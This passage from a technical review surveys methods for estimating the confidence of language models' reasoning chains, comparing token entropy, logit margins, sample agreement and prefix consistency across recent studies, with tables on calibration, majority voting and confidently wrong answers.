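Few of the chains had a step 7, and the paper gives their number as 42 in one place and 25 in another. If the confidence stayed near 0.82, an ECE of 0.312 means about half of these chains ended in a correct answer. The rise in ECE may therefore show only that problems with long solutions are harder. Comparing early and late steps of the same chains would show whether ECE also rises within a chain. Zhao also reports a rank correlation of 0.27 between step number and ECE, which is too low for eight ECE values that never fall from one step to the next.

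For the other quantity, Zhao had the model complete the chain five times after each step and computed the entropy of the five final answers. A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Monotone chains reached the correct answer 68.8% of the time, and the others 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness.

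With the same model, the more often the entropy rose, the less often the answer was correct, on both the full GSM8K test set and 500 MATH problems.

| Rises in entropy | GSM8K: chains | GSM8K: correct | MATH: chains | MATH: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

A long chain has more opportunities for a rise, but in the 300-problem sample the association remained after Zhao controlled for length. It also appeared with Mistral 7B, at 72.3% against 37.6%. The size of the effect is less certain. Three further runs with Qwen on 300 problems each gave gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points instead of 22. Results on the full test set imply an overall accuracy of about 89.5%, far above the 63% in the first sample with the same model. The paper does not explain the difference.

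In the first sample, agreement between three complete chains did at least as well as Zhao's monotone entropy method. When Zhao kept the 73.7% of problems that each method ranked as most reliable, 70.6% of the answers selected by agreement were correct, compared with 68.8% for monotone entropy. Agreement used about 830 tokens per problem, and monotone entropy used about 1,500.

Entropy can still be low when all the continuations share a mistake. Zhao first measures entropy after the first step, so a chain that starts with the date 1662 may have zero entropy throughout and count as monotone even though its answer is wrong. In the first sample, 69 of the 221 monotone chains had wrong answers.

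### Training a model to predict success

Comparing continuations with the correct answer instead of with each other can reveal an early error. In FineCE, Han and colleagues train a model to predict the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The method needs correct answers only during training.

To build the training data, Han and colleagues sample complete answers to a question, cut them off partway and have the model finish each fragment many times. The fragment's target score is the share of correct endings. A complete answer gets 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Repeatedly cutting and finishing every fragment would require a very large number of samples, so they group fragments with similar meanings and continue only from one representative of each group. With 30 samples, two rounds of cutting and five groups, for instance, this reduces the number of generated texts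 per question from 27,930 to 330.

The trained model can estimate its confidence at the end of each paragraph, after a fixed number of tokens, or wherever the token entropy exceeds a threshold. In a comparison on three datasets, estimates made at paragraph ends were slightly better calibrated overall. An optional extension revises an early score by blending it with the scores of later text from several sampled continuations. On a set of common-sense questions, this lowered the ECE of Llama 2 7B at the first paragraph from 0.153 to 0.126, but it requires generating more text.

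Han and colleagues tested FineCE without this extension on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and six question sets. After the first paragraph of an answer, FineCE predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. LECO, an existing method that scores answers step by step, reached 0.53 to 0.64 at the same point.

FineCE's target still measures how likely the chain is to succeed, not whether the latest claim is true. A true first step in a difficult problem may have a target of 0.2 because the model usually fails later. A fragment with two wrong dates can have a target close to 1 if the errors cancel out.

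### Finding the same claim in other chains

To score a step by agreement between complete chains, a program has to find the same claim in the other chains, and it may not be there. One chain may subtract 1660 from 1703 directly, while another counts 40 years from 1660 to 1700 and then adds three. The claim about the 40 years is true, but few other chains will contain it. A low share of supporting chains can therefore reflect an unusual method rather than a doubtful claim.

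A program may fail to match steps from two chains even when they make the same claim. Steps often depend on their context. "So the gap is 43 years" does not name the two events, and "x = 5" can refer to different quantities in two solutions. Chains also divide their reasoning into steps differently, and a test that requires implication in both directions would not match a step that gives both dates with one that gives only the founding date.

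Liang and colleagues use such a two-way test to merge equivalent steps from several chains into a graph, in which each path from the question to an answer is one line of reasoning. Ten chains of five steps contain 50 steps and 1,225 pairs, which require up to 2,450 checks of whether one step implies another. The method uses the shape of the graph and the token scores of its steps to compute one uncertainty score for the whole question, which does not identify which step is wrong.

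Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim in a biography into a separate question, which avoids the search for matching steps. For a calculation, the question would have to include the earlier results, such as "How many years passed between 1662 and 1703?" Consistent answers would confirm the subtraction but not the date.

### Tests against labelled claims

*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, compares token probability, agreement and stated confidence using labels for single claims within the reasoning. To make matching easier, the researchers had the models write each piece of evidence in a fixed form of subject, relation and object, such as "Tokyo Tower, height, 333 m". They considered it impractical to group free-form chains.

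The main test used 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. GPT-4.1 compared the models' evidence with reference facts in the dataset, and its judgements matched human ones in 93% to 100% of 300 checked cases. Token probability was the geometric mean of the probabilities of a claim's tokens. Agreement was the share of ten samples that contained the claim. The table gives each method's ECE and, in brackets, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which measures how accurate the claims are when one keeps only the most confident ones. A larger area is better, but it also depends on how often the model is right, so it is not comparable with AUROC.

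| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.095 (0.816) | not available | not available |
| Agreement | 0.172 (0.781) | 0.190 (0.733) | 0.107 (0.695) |
| Stated confidence per claim | 0.297 (0.791) | 0.316 (0.710) | 0.508 (0.574) |
| Stated confidence for the whole chain | 0.295 (0.728) | 0.285 (0.712) | 0.516 (0.545) |

Token probability was best for GPT-4.1-mini. For the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, agreement was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.096 compared with 0.140. These results are not fully comparable because the two methods may have scored different claims. The agreement method scores the most common set of claims from the ten samples, while the token method scores claims from a single output.

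Scores for single claims also helped to find correct answers that rest on false evidence. For example, one question is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. A model that dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980 instead of 1951 still gives the right answer, because Tarantino's came later. In earlier work on the same dataset, 31% of cases had a correct answer with faulty reasoning. The claim scores detected such cases with an AUROC of up to 0.84.

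These results may not carry over to calculations, where each step depends on the numbers before it. The award dates of two directors, by contrast, are separate facts, and an error in one does not make the other look more certain.

Ishii and colleagues did not compare their scores with a process reward model, a network trained to judge each step of a solution. Lee and colleagues made that comparison indirectly. In their method, STEER, a small model writes the reasoning until a step has a low confidence score, and a larger model then writes the next step. A competing method, RSD, uses a process reward model to determine when the larger model should rewrite a step. The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with the relative computation in brackets.

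| Method | Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 36.2% (10.8) | 35.3% (2.5) |
| Large model only | 44.9% (29.4) | 38.7% (13.1) |
| RSD, with a process reward model | 43.8% (29.2) | 40.5% (10.0) |
| STEER, with the top logit | 44.9% (24.0) | 39.3% (8.1) |

The process reward model led to higher accuracy than the logit score with the Qwen models, the family it was trained on. With Gemma, for which Lee and colleagues knew of no such verifier, the logit score did slightly better and needed less computation. This suggests that a trained verifier loses some of its advantage on other model families. But the two methods also differ in when they call the larger model, and the experiment measured only final answers, so it does not show which signal better identifies a false step.

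## When do entropy, margin and agreement contradict one another?

Token entropy, the logit margin and agreement can conflict on the same claim, because uncertainty can appear in the wording, at the token that states the claim, or only in differences between samples. The table shows three such conflicts, again with invented numbers for the Royal Society example.

| Conflict | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
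| High token entropy, full agreement | After "The Royal Society was founded in", the model may write "1660", "November" or "London", but every sample dates the founding to 1660 | Many wordings, one content |
| Near-certain answer tokens, split samples | Seven of ten chains answer 43 and three answer 41, each with a probability of 0.99 | Each chain settled on a founding date before it reached the answer |
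| Low average entropy, one doubtful claim | A chain of 600 tokens has an entropy of 1.22 nats at one date and 0.10 nats at every other token | Dilution: one token hardly changes the average |

In the first row, "1662" has zero probability and the other three words keep their relative shares of the probability. The entropy is still 0.90 nats, but none of it comes from doubt about the year. In the third row, the doubtful date raises the chain's average entropy only from 0.100 to 0.102 nats.

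The second row needs more explanation. If the remaining 0.01 goes to a single rival number, every chain has a margin of 4.6 nats at its answer, whether it answers 43 or 41. The entropy of the answer $A$ over all the chains $R$ that the model might write has two parts:

$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A; R)$$

$H(A \mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains at the answer token once the chain is written. The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the part of the total entropy that depends on which chain the model writes. Here the total is 0.61 nats, of which 0.06 nats remain at the answer token. About nine tenths of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of chain, which affects agreement but isn't captured by a score at the answer token.

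Agreement looks like the best guide in the first two rows. On hard questions, however, it can fail as well.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured all three signals on the same problems from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each wrote at least 64 chains of reasoning per question at a temperature of 0.7.

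For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a majority vote over 64 samples. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen (95% interval 49.5% to 63.6%) and on 65.7% for Llama (59.1% to 71.7%), but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, as an invented set of ten questions shows. On six of them, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and every other answer less often. A single sample is therefore right 34% of the time on average. A vote over very many samples gets the six wrong and the four right, for an accuracy of 40%.

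Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 questions and fixed the predictions before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least 33% of the questions for both models, and the results were 60.3% and 65.6%. This was an easy test for Llama, whose single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the option a model chose most often had no connection with the right one, it would be wrong on three quarters of four-option questions.

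A workshop at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, accepted the first version of the paper, which appeared in August 2026. That version contained the voting results but not the margin measurements, which Bahuguna added in a later revision that no reviewer has seen.

### High agreement, low accuracy

The next table sorts the questions by agreement among the samples and shows how often the most common answer was right.

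| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: correct | Llama: questions | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Agreement was badly calibrated for both models. Bahuguna goes further and writes that agreement does not track correctness, which fits Llama better than Qwen. Qwen's most common answer was right on 31 of the 59 questions with high agreement (53%), compared with 42 of the other 139 (30%). In Llama's top agreement group, only 10 of 35 answers were correct (29%). The 95% interval is 16% to 45%, so the data do not establish that Llama's accuracy falls as agreement rises.

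Bahuguna also tested whether agreement could determine when to vote over 64 samples. The program drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise it voted over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as voting on every question, with an average of only about 40 to 46 samples per question. Someone who knew the right answers and chose the best number of samples for each question could have reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those two figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure accuracy.

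Bahuguna leaves the failure of agreement as an open problem and argues that calling it overconfidence does not explain it.

The questions alone do not seem to explain the failure. *How Language Models Fail*, a preprint by Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), used 15 samples per question on the same benchmark, with Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 122 billion parameters. Agreement predicted wrong answers with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against about 0.42 for token-level measures from a single chain, including entropy and the margin. Adding the token-level measures to agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, but with only 198 questions, the intervals for these gains include zero.

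### Dilution

In Bahuguna's study, using average token entropy to decide when to stop sampling failed to improve accuracy over a full vote of 64 answers. The program sampled four answers and accepted the most common one if the average entropy of their reasoning chains was below a threshold. Otherwise, it took the full vote. On the 151 later questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8%, the same as with a single sample or a full vote. Llama's was about 30.5%, the same as with a full vote.

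Qwen's chains had an average of 602 tokens, so the answer token has a weight of about 1/602 in the average. In a subset of 2,560 chains, Bahuguna found these values:

| Tokens included | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Whole chain | 0.2232 |
| Everything except the answer token | 0.2237 |
| Answer token only | 0.0536 |

Removing the answer changes the average by 0.0005 nats, so a threshold on the average is effectively a threshold on the rest of the text. The measurement used the five most probable tokens at each position. The choice of subset cannot be reproduced, but the full set of 12,672 chains gave nearly the same result.

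In Qwen's chains, the average understates the model's confidence in a nearly certain answer because the surrounding text is less certain, whereas in the invented example it overstates confidence in a doubtful date because the surrounding text is confident. In both cases the average is a poor measure of confidence in the token of interest.

Bahuguna concludes that the average mostly measures fluency. But the other 601 tokens include the intermediate claims, where a chain may use one of two dates or formulas. The experiment did not score those claims separately, so it does not show that entropy is uninformative there. The average did weakly predict which questions voting would hurt, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama.

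### Saturation at the answer token

To avoid dilution, Bahuguna scored only the answer token. Qwen wrote 64 new chains per question, and Bahuguna computed the margin between the option letter it wrote and the next most probable option letter. The analysis focused on dissenting samples, whose answer differs from the most common one for their question. If the margin reflected the doubt that appears as disagreement, these samples should have small margins.

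Half of them had a margin of at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter more than 700 million times as probable as its nearest rival. At least 75.5% had a margin above 10 nats, a probability ratio of about 22,000. The answer token is saturated, meaning its probability is so close to 1 that it reflects hardly any doubt. This is the same conflict as in the 43 and 41 chains, but with far larger margins.

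Bahuguna had registered predictions that the dissenting samples would have a median margin of at least 15 nats and that at least 60% of them would have margins above 10 nats. Both predictions held in a single test on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used. The paper infers that the option is determined earlier in the chain and that the answer only records it. The margins support this inference, but they do not show where in the chain the option is determined.

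All of these results come from one model. Bahuguna registered a replication on a second model and collected samples for it, but about 29% of the chains reached the length limit. Scoring only the finished chains would have favoured questions with short solutions, so Bahuguna has not evaluated the replication.

### Pooled samples and single questions

When Bahuguna pooled Qwen's samples from all 198 questions, the margin still carried some information about correctness. It was above 10 nats in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.86 percentage points (95% interval 1.60 to 9.94).

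The second comparison was between correct and incorrect samples for the same question, using the 186 questions that had at least one of each. The average difference in margin was −0.0142, with an interval from −0.0501 to 0.0215. For a given question, a larger margin did not detectably favour the correct answer.

Two invented questions with 100 samples each show how a score can pass the first comparison and fail the second.

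| | Correct samples | Of these, above 10 nats | Incorrect samples | Of these, above 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard question | 10 | 7 (70%) | 90 | 63 (70%) |
| Both together | 100 | 88 (88%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Within each question, correct and incorrect samples have large margins equally often. Pooling the questions produces a gap of 16 percentage points because most correct samples come from the easy question, where all margins tend to be larger. A margin like this helps in deciding which question to check, but not in deciding whether to believe 43 or 41.

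The interval within questions includes small positive differences and overlaps with the interval for the pooled result. The registered predictions did not cover this comparison, which uses only one cut-off, at 10 nats. Bahuguna points out that a rule combining the margin with agreement or chain length might still work.

### Answers without a reasoning chain

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a Google DeepMind preprint, Kumaran (2026) found that answer probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning mode off) answered multiple-choice questions by writing only the label of an option. Kumaran converted the labels' log-probabilities into a confidence score, using a temperature fitted on separate questions. Across two question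 sets, this score had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

This does not contradict Bahuguna's within-question result. Kumaran collected one answer per question, so every comparison is between different questions, as in Bahuguna's pooled analysis, where correct answers also had larger margins.

The models in Kumaran's main test also answered without writing out any reasoning first. A model that gives the number of years directly has not already written a founding date, so its probability can still be split between 43 and 41 at the answer token.

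Kumaran's results for reasoning models support this explanation. After a long chain of reasoning, the answer probabilities were so saturated that Kumaran usually had to interrupt the chain at 95% of its length and read them there. In four of the seven comparisons where log-probabilities were available, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the log-probabilities did. Without reasoning, the log-probabilities were better on both question sets.

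Kumaran's main experiment showed another conflict, between answer probabilities and stated confidence. After a model answered and rated its confidence, it saw the answer again in a separate prompt and decided whether to give it to a user or withhold it. Confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. The log-probabilities predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

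Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the log-probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). A model can therefore state high confidence in an answer with a modest token probability because it is inclined to give that answer rather than withhold it.

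### When a chain settles on its answer

In the preprint *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the point where a model commits to an answer. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the probability of that answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in probability the "commitment boundary". They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions.

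The rise was often sudden. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the chain's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, confidence could be high in a different answer that the chain later dropped.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. These figures are not fully comparable, because the model still had the intact early reasoning when the later text was changed, but had only the altered text when the earlier part was changed.

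Many sentences after the boundary began by hedging or rechecking. Words that signal this can have high token entropy, as Wang and colleagues found for "wait" and "however", so a chain may contain high-entropy tokens long after its answer has settled.

These results probably overstate how sharply a typical chain commits to an answer. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model failed to answer correctly without reasoning and the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This guarantees a large total rise and favours chains that end correctly.

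Thoria and colleagues use "commitment point" differently, to mean the length of text from which token-level uncertainty best predicts a wrong final answer. They computed entropy, the difference between the top two probabilities, and three similar measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each chain. If an early portion predicted errors better than the full chain, they classified the model as having a commitment point on that dataset.

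Thoria and colleagues found such a point in 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. The early portion improved the PR-AUC by only 0.013 on average, and in most of the 14 cases the interval for the improvement included zero. A combination entered this group only if its difference was positive, so the fact that all 14 differences are positive, which they cite as evidence, adds no support. The study weakly supports the idea that later tokens dilute an early sign of failure, but it does not show that most chains have such a point.

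### Rewriting the end of a chain

If a model's uncertainty lies in which reasoning chain it samples, resampling part of the chain may reveal it. In the preprint *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (May 2026), Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model generate the rest again. A chain is prefix-consistent if the new ending leads to the same answer. The method doesn't need token probabilities.

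They tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems. The table gives the results for the science problems. To get each AUROC value, they compared samples only within the same question, then averaged over the questions that had both right and wrong samples.

| Model | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated | AUROC, prefix consistency | AUROC, self-certainty | AUROC, P(True) |
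|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron 2 9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Right answers stayed the same after the rewriting more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Prefix consistency had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80 and was the best signal in 15 of the 20. For Ministral on the science problems, self-certainty was worse than chance, with wrong chains scoring higher than right ones in about two pairs out of three.

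However, token probabilities were sometimes informative within a question. For GPT-OSS-120B, average token confidence over the end of the chain reached 0.73 and 0.70 on two of the mathematics competitions, slightly better than prefix consistency. Bahuguna's result for a single answer token in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore not extend to scores that cover more of the chain, or to reasoning models.

The difference in repetition can correct a majority vote. Suppose that only two answers occur and the vote counts only chains that repeat their answer. If $\pi$ is the share of samples with the right answer, and $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which right and wrong answers repeat, the right answer wins a large vote when

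$$\pi\, r_C > (1-\pi)\, r_W$$

With the average rates for GPT-OSS-120B in the table, this requires $\pi$ to exceed about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary vote. The gain is likely to be smaller on harder questions, where it is most needed, because $r_C$ is lower for them. In their experiments, Iwase and colleagues gave repeated answers extra weight instead of discarding the others. Across the 20 combinations, this came close to the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

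The repetition rates also suggest that not all chains settle early. Scalena and colleagues and Iwase and colleagues both tested gpt-oss-20b on problems from the 2025 AIME. When Iwase and colleagues regenerated the final quarter of each chain, 87.8% of right answers stayed the same, but only 42.6% of wrong ones did. Many wrong chains had evidently not settled three-quarters of the way through. Scalena and colleagues would have missed most of these because their selection favoured chains that ended correctly.

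Prefix consistency would not separate the 43 and 41 chains, because both dates would normally appear in the first 75% of the text, which stays fixed. Cutting earlier, before the founding date, would let the model generate the year again, but a program has no advance information about which claim to cut before.

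## Why do samples agree on wrong answers?

Samples agree on a wrong answer when the model gives that answer a high probability. The samples share the same weights and prompt and differ only in the random choice of tokens, so an error that comes from the weights or the prompt tends to appear in every sample. Taking more samples reduces noise (chance variation between samples) but not bias (a constant pull towards one wrong answer).

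Suppose a model dates the founding of the Royal Society to 1662 in 70% of samples and to the correct year, 1660, in the rest. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but a majority vote over 15 samples is wrong about 95% of the time. Voting lowered accuracy in this way on most of the GPQA questions in Bahuguna's study. If the model answers 1662 in 99% of samples, all the answers match in about 90% of ten-sample batches, and nothing in them shows that the year is wrong.

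### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (EMNLP 2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues call such cases self-consistent errors. They took a model's greedy answer to each question, kept the wrong ones, and drew 15 more samples for each at a temperature of 0.5. An error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing; otherwise it is inconsistent. Two answers are judged to mean the same thing if each implies the other.

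The boundary depends on these settings. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time passes the 15-sample test in only 46% of attempts. The low temperature also makes agreement more likely.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the mistakes. The counts do not show whether the larger models kept the smaller models' misconceptions or consistently repeated errors that had varied in the smaller models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers also coincide more often when reasoning is switched on.

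To test detection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. Both had the same number of errors and of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
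| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If all samples agree on every error in the test set, nearly every error has an entropy of zero. Some correct answers have higher entropy, so the errors look more certain than the correct answers and the AUROC can fall below 0.5. Across four models and both question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

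It is more informative that the other methods also did worse, because Tan and colleagues did not use those methods' scores to select the errors. Even the classifier, which was trained on labelled answers, separated self-consistent errors from correct answers less well.

### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

A user who accepts unanimous answers needs to know what share of them are wrong. This differs from the share of wrong answers that are unanimous, which measures how many errors an agreement check misses.

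The data for both come from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a paper accepted for a conference on AI in finance. Three open models answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, each requiring a calculation from an excerpt of a company's financial filings. Wang compared each greedy answer with eight more samples. The last column is calculated from Wang's counts.

| Model | All answers: wrong | Unanimous answers: wrong | Wrong answers: unanimous |
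|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | about 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 15% | 13% |

Llama made the most mistakes but seldom gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so an agreement check would miss only 13% of its errors, compared with 62% of Qwen's. The models are similar in size, so a check that works well on one model can work poorly on another of the same scale.

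In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 financial questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or translating the text, rather than simply resampling answers. For each kind of change, they compared the original answer with the answers to three altered versions, so each question appears several times in the results.

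| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova emphasise that 60% of the wrong answers had high consistency. But highly consistent answers were wrong only 5.8% of the time, so consistency still separated safer answers from riskier ones. They also report that the result hardly depends on the threshold, which is partly a consequence of comparing only four answers. If their entropy-based score is normalised by the maximum entropy for four answers, a three-to-one split scores about 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 upwards requires all four to agree.

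Agreement can also be the best of the signals that take little compute. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an Apple on-device model, found that visible features of the text hardly distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers. But agreement among five samples had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best single-answer signal on trivia questions and 0.11 higher on school mathematics.

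### High agreement on hard questions

On harder questions, high agreement can be much weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the July 2026 preprint *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding analysed 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions. Fifty-three students in a graduate course had collected them at a temperature of 1, with 50 samples for each GPQA Diamond or AIME question. Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right for each of 12 groups of runs, which covered eight combinations of model, prompt type and benchmark. The correlations were all positive but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59.

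The table covers GPQA questions that the models answered without being told to reason step by step. The mini version had three such groups, and the table shows the one tested on the same questions as GPT-4.1.

| Model | Average agreement | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong overall | Wrong at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 62% | 48% | 36% |
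| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most often, but their agreement was the weakest indicator of correctness. Answers with agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%), only 4 percentage points below the model's overall error rate. For the mini version, the difference was 12 points.

The same confident errors often appeared in different students' samples. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Some questions had only one tester, so a single student's result decided whether they counted. A few questions may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

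The students may also have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Ding therefore repeated part of the test with recorded versions from April 2025, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples for each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than the mini version's did (0.89 compared with 0.82), while both models were right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1.

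OpenAI has released several newer generations since then, so the 48% figure should not be used as an estimate for current models. In an exploratory test on the same 48 questions, Ding found a similar pattern in three Claude models. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, at 0.94, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. This test used only ten samples per question and did not control the temperature.

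### How much agreement does a fixed preference explain?

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to examine why samples agree on wrong answers. A model may have a fixed tendency to give one particular wrong answer to a question. Independent samples would then agree as often as that tendency implies. Agreement above that level would need another explanation.

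For each set of samples whose most common answer was wrong, they estimated the model's answer frequencies from other sets for the same question. They then simulated independent samples with those frequencies, kept the simulated sets that also produced a wrong consensus, and calculated a ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in the simulated wrong sets}}{\text{average agreement in the actual wrong sets}}$$

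If the other sets give 1662 in 70% of samples, independent draws would agree on 1662 about 70% of the time. If the actual set also has an agreement of 0.70, $\phi$ is 1 and the preference explains all of the agreement. If the actual agreement is 0.88, $\phi$ is 0.80 and a fifth of the agreement remains unexplained.

| Data | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 models, from Ding's audit | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
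| Five open Qwen and Gemma models, newly sampled | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

The open models should show a ratio near 1. Separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws, so their rate of agreement depends only on how often the model gives each answer. The researchers confirmed by simulation that the values above 1 come from estimating these frequencies with few samples.

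The lower ratios for GPT-4.1 therefore suggest that something changed between sets. The students' different prompts are an obvious possible cause, because one prompt might favour 1662 and another 1663. When preferences varied from set to set in the simulation, it produced more than enough agreement to account for the AIME results. But all the GPT-4.1 samples came from the students and all the open-model samples from one fixed procedure, so Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the procedure from a difference between the models.

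Whatever caused that difference, independent samples can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model gives that answer a high probability. The decomposition does not show why the probability is high.

### Where might the preference come from?

Researchers have proposed at least four causes: a preference for an option's position, a learned misconception, a shortcut, and a misread question. These studies provide direct experimental evidence only for the position preference.

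Ding tested whether the order of the options affects a model's answers, using 48 GPQA questions with 12 correct answers at each of the letters A to D. GPT-4.1 and its mini version answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. If a model chose options purely by their content, its most common answer would stay the same across orders. It stayed the same on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for the mini version. Regardless of which option was at D, both models chose that letter about 15% of the time, compared with 25% if choices were spread evenly.

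Ordinary resampling keeps the options in the same order, so a preference for a position looks like confidence in the answer. If the order changed between samples, that preference would show up as disagreement. Ding reports the stability of all answers together, including correct and uncertain ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the wrong consensus comes from position. Position cannot explain repeated errors on AIME or FinQA, where the model writes a number rather than choosing an option.

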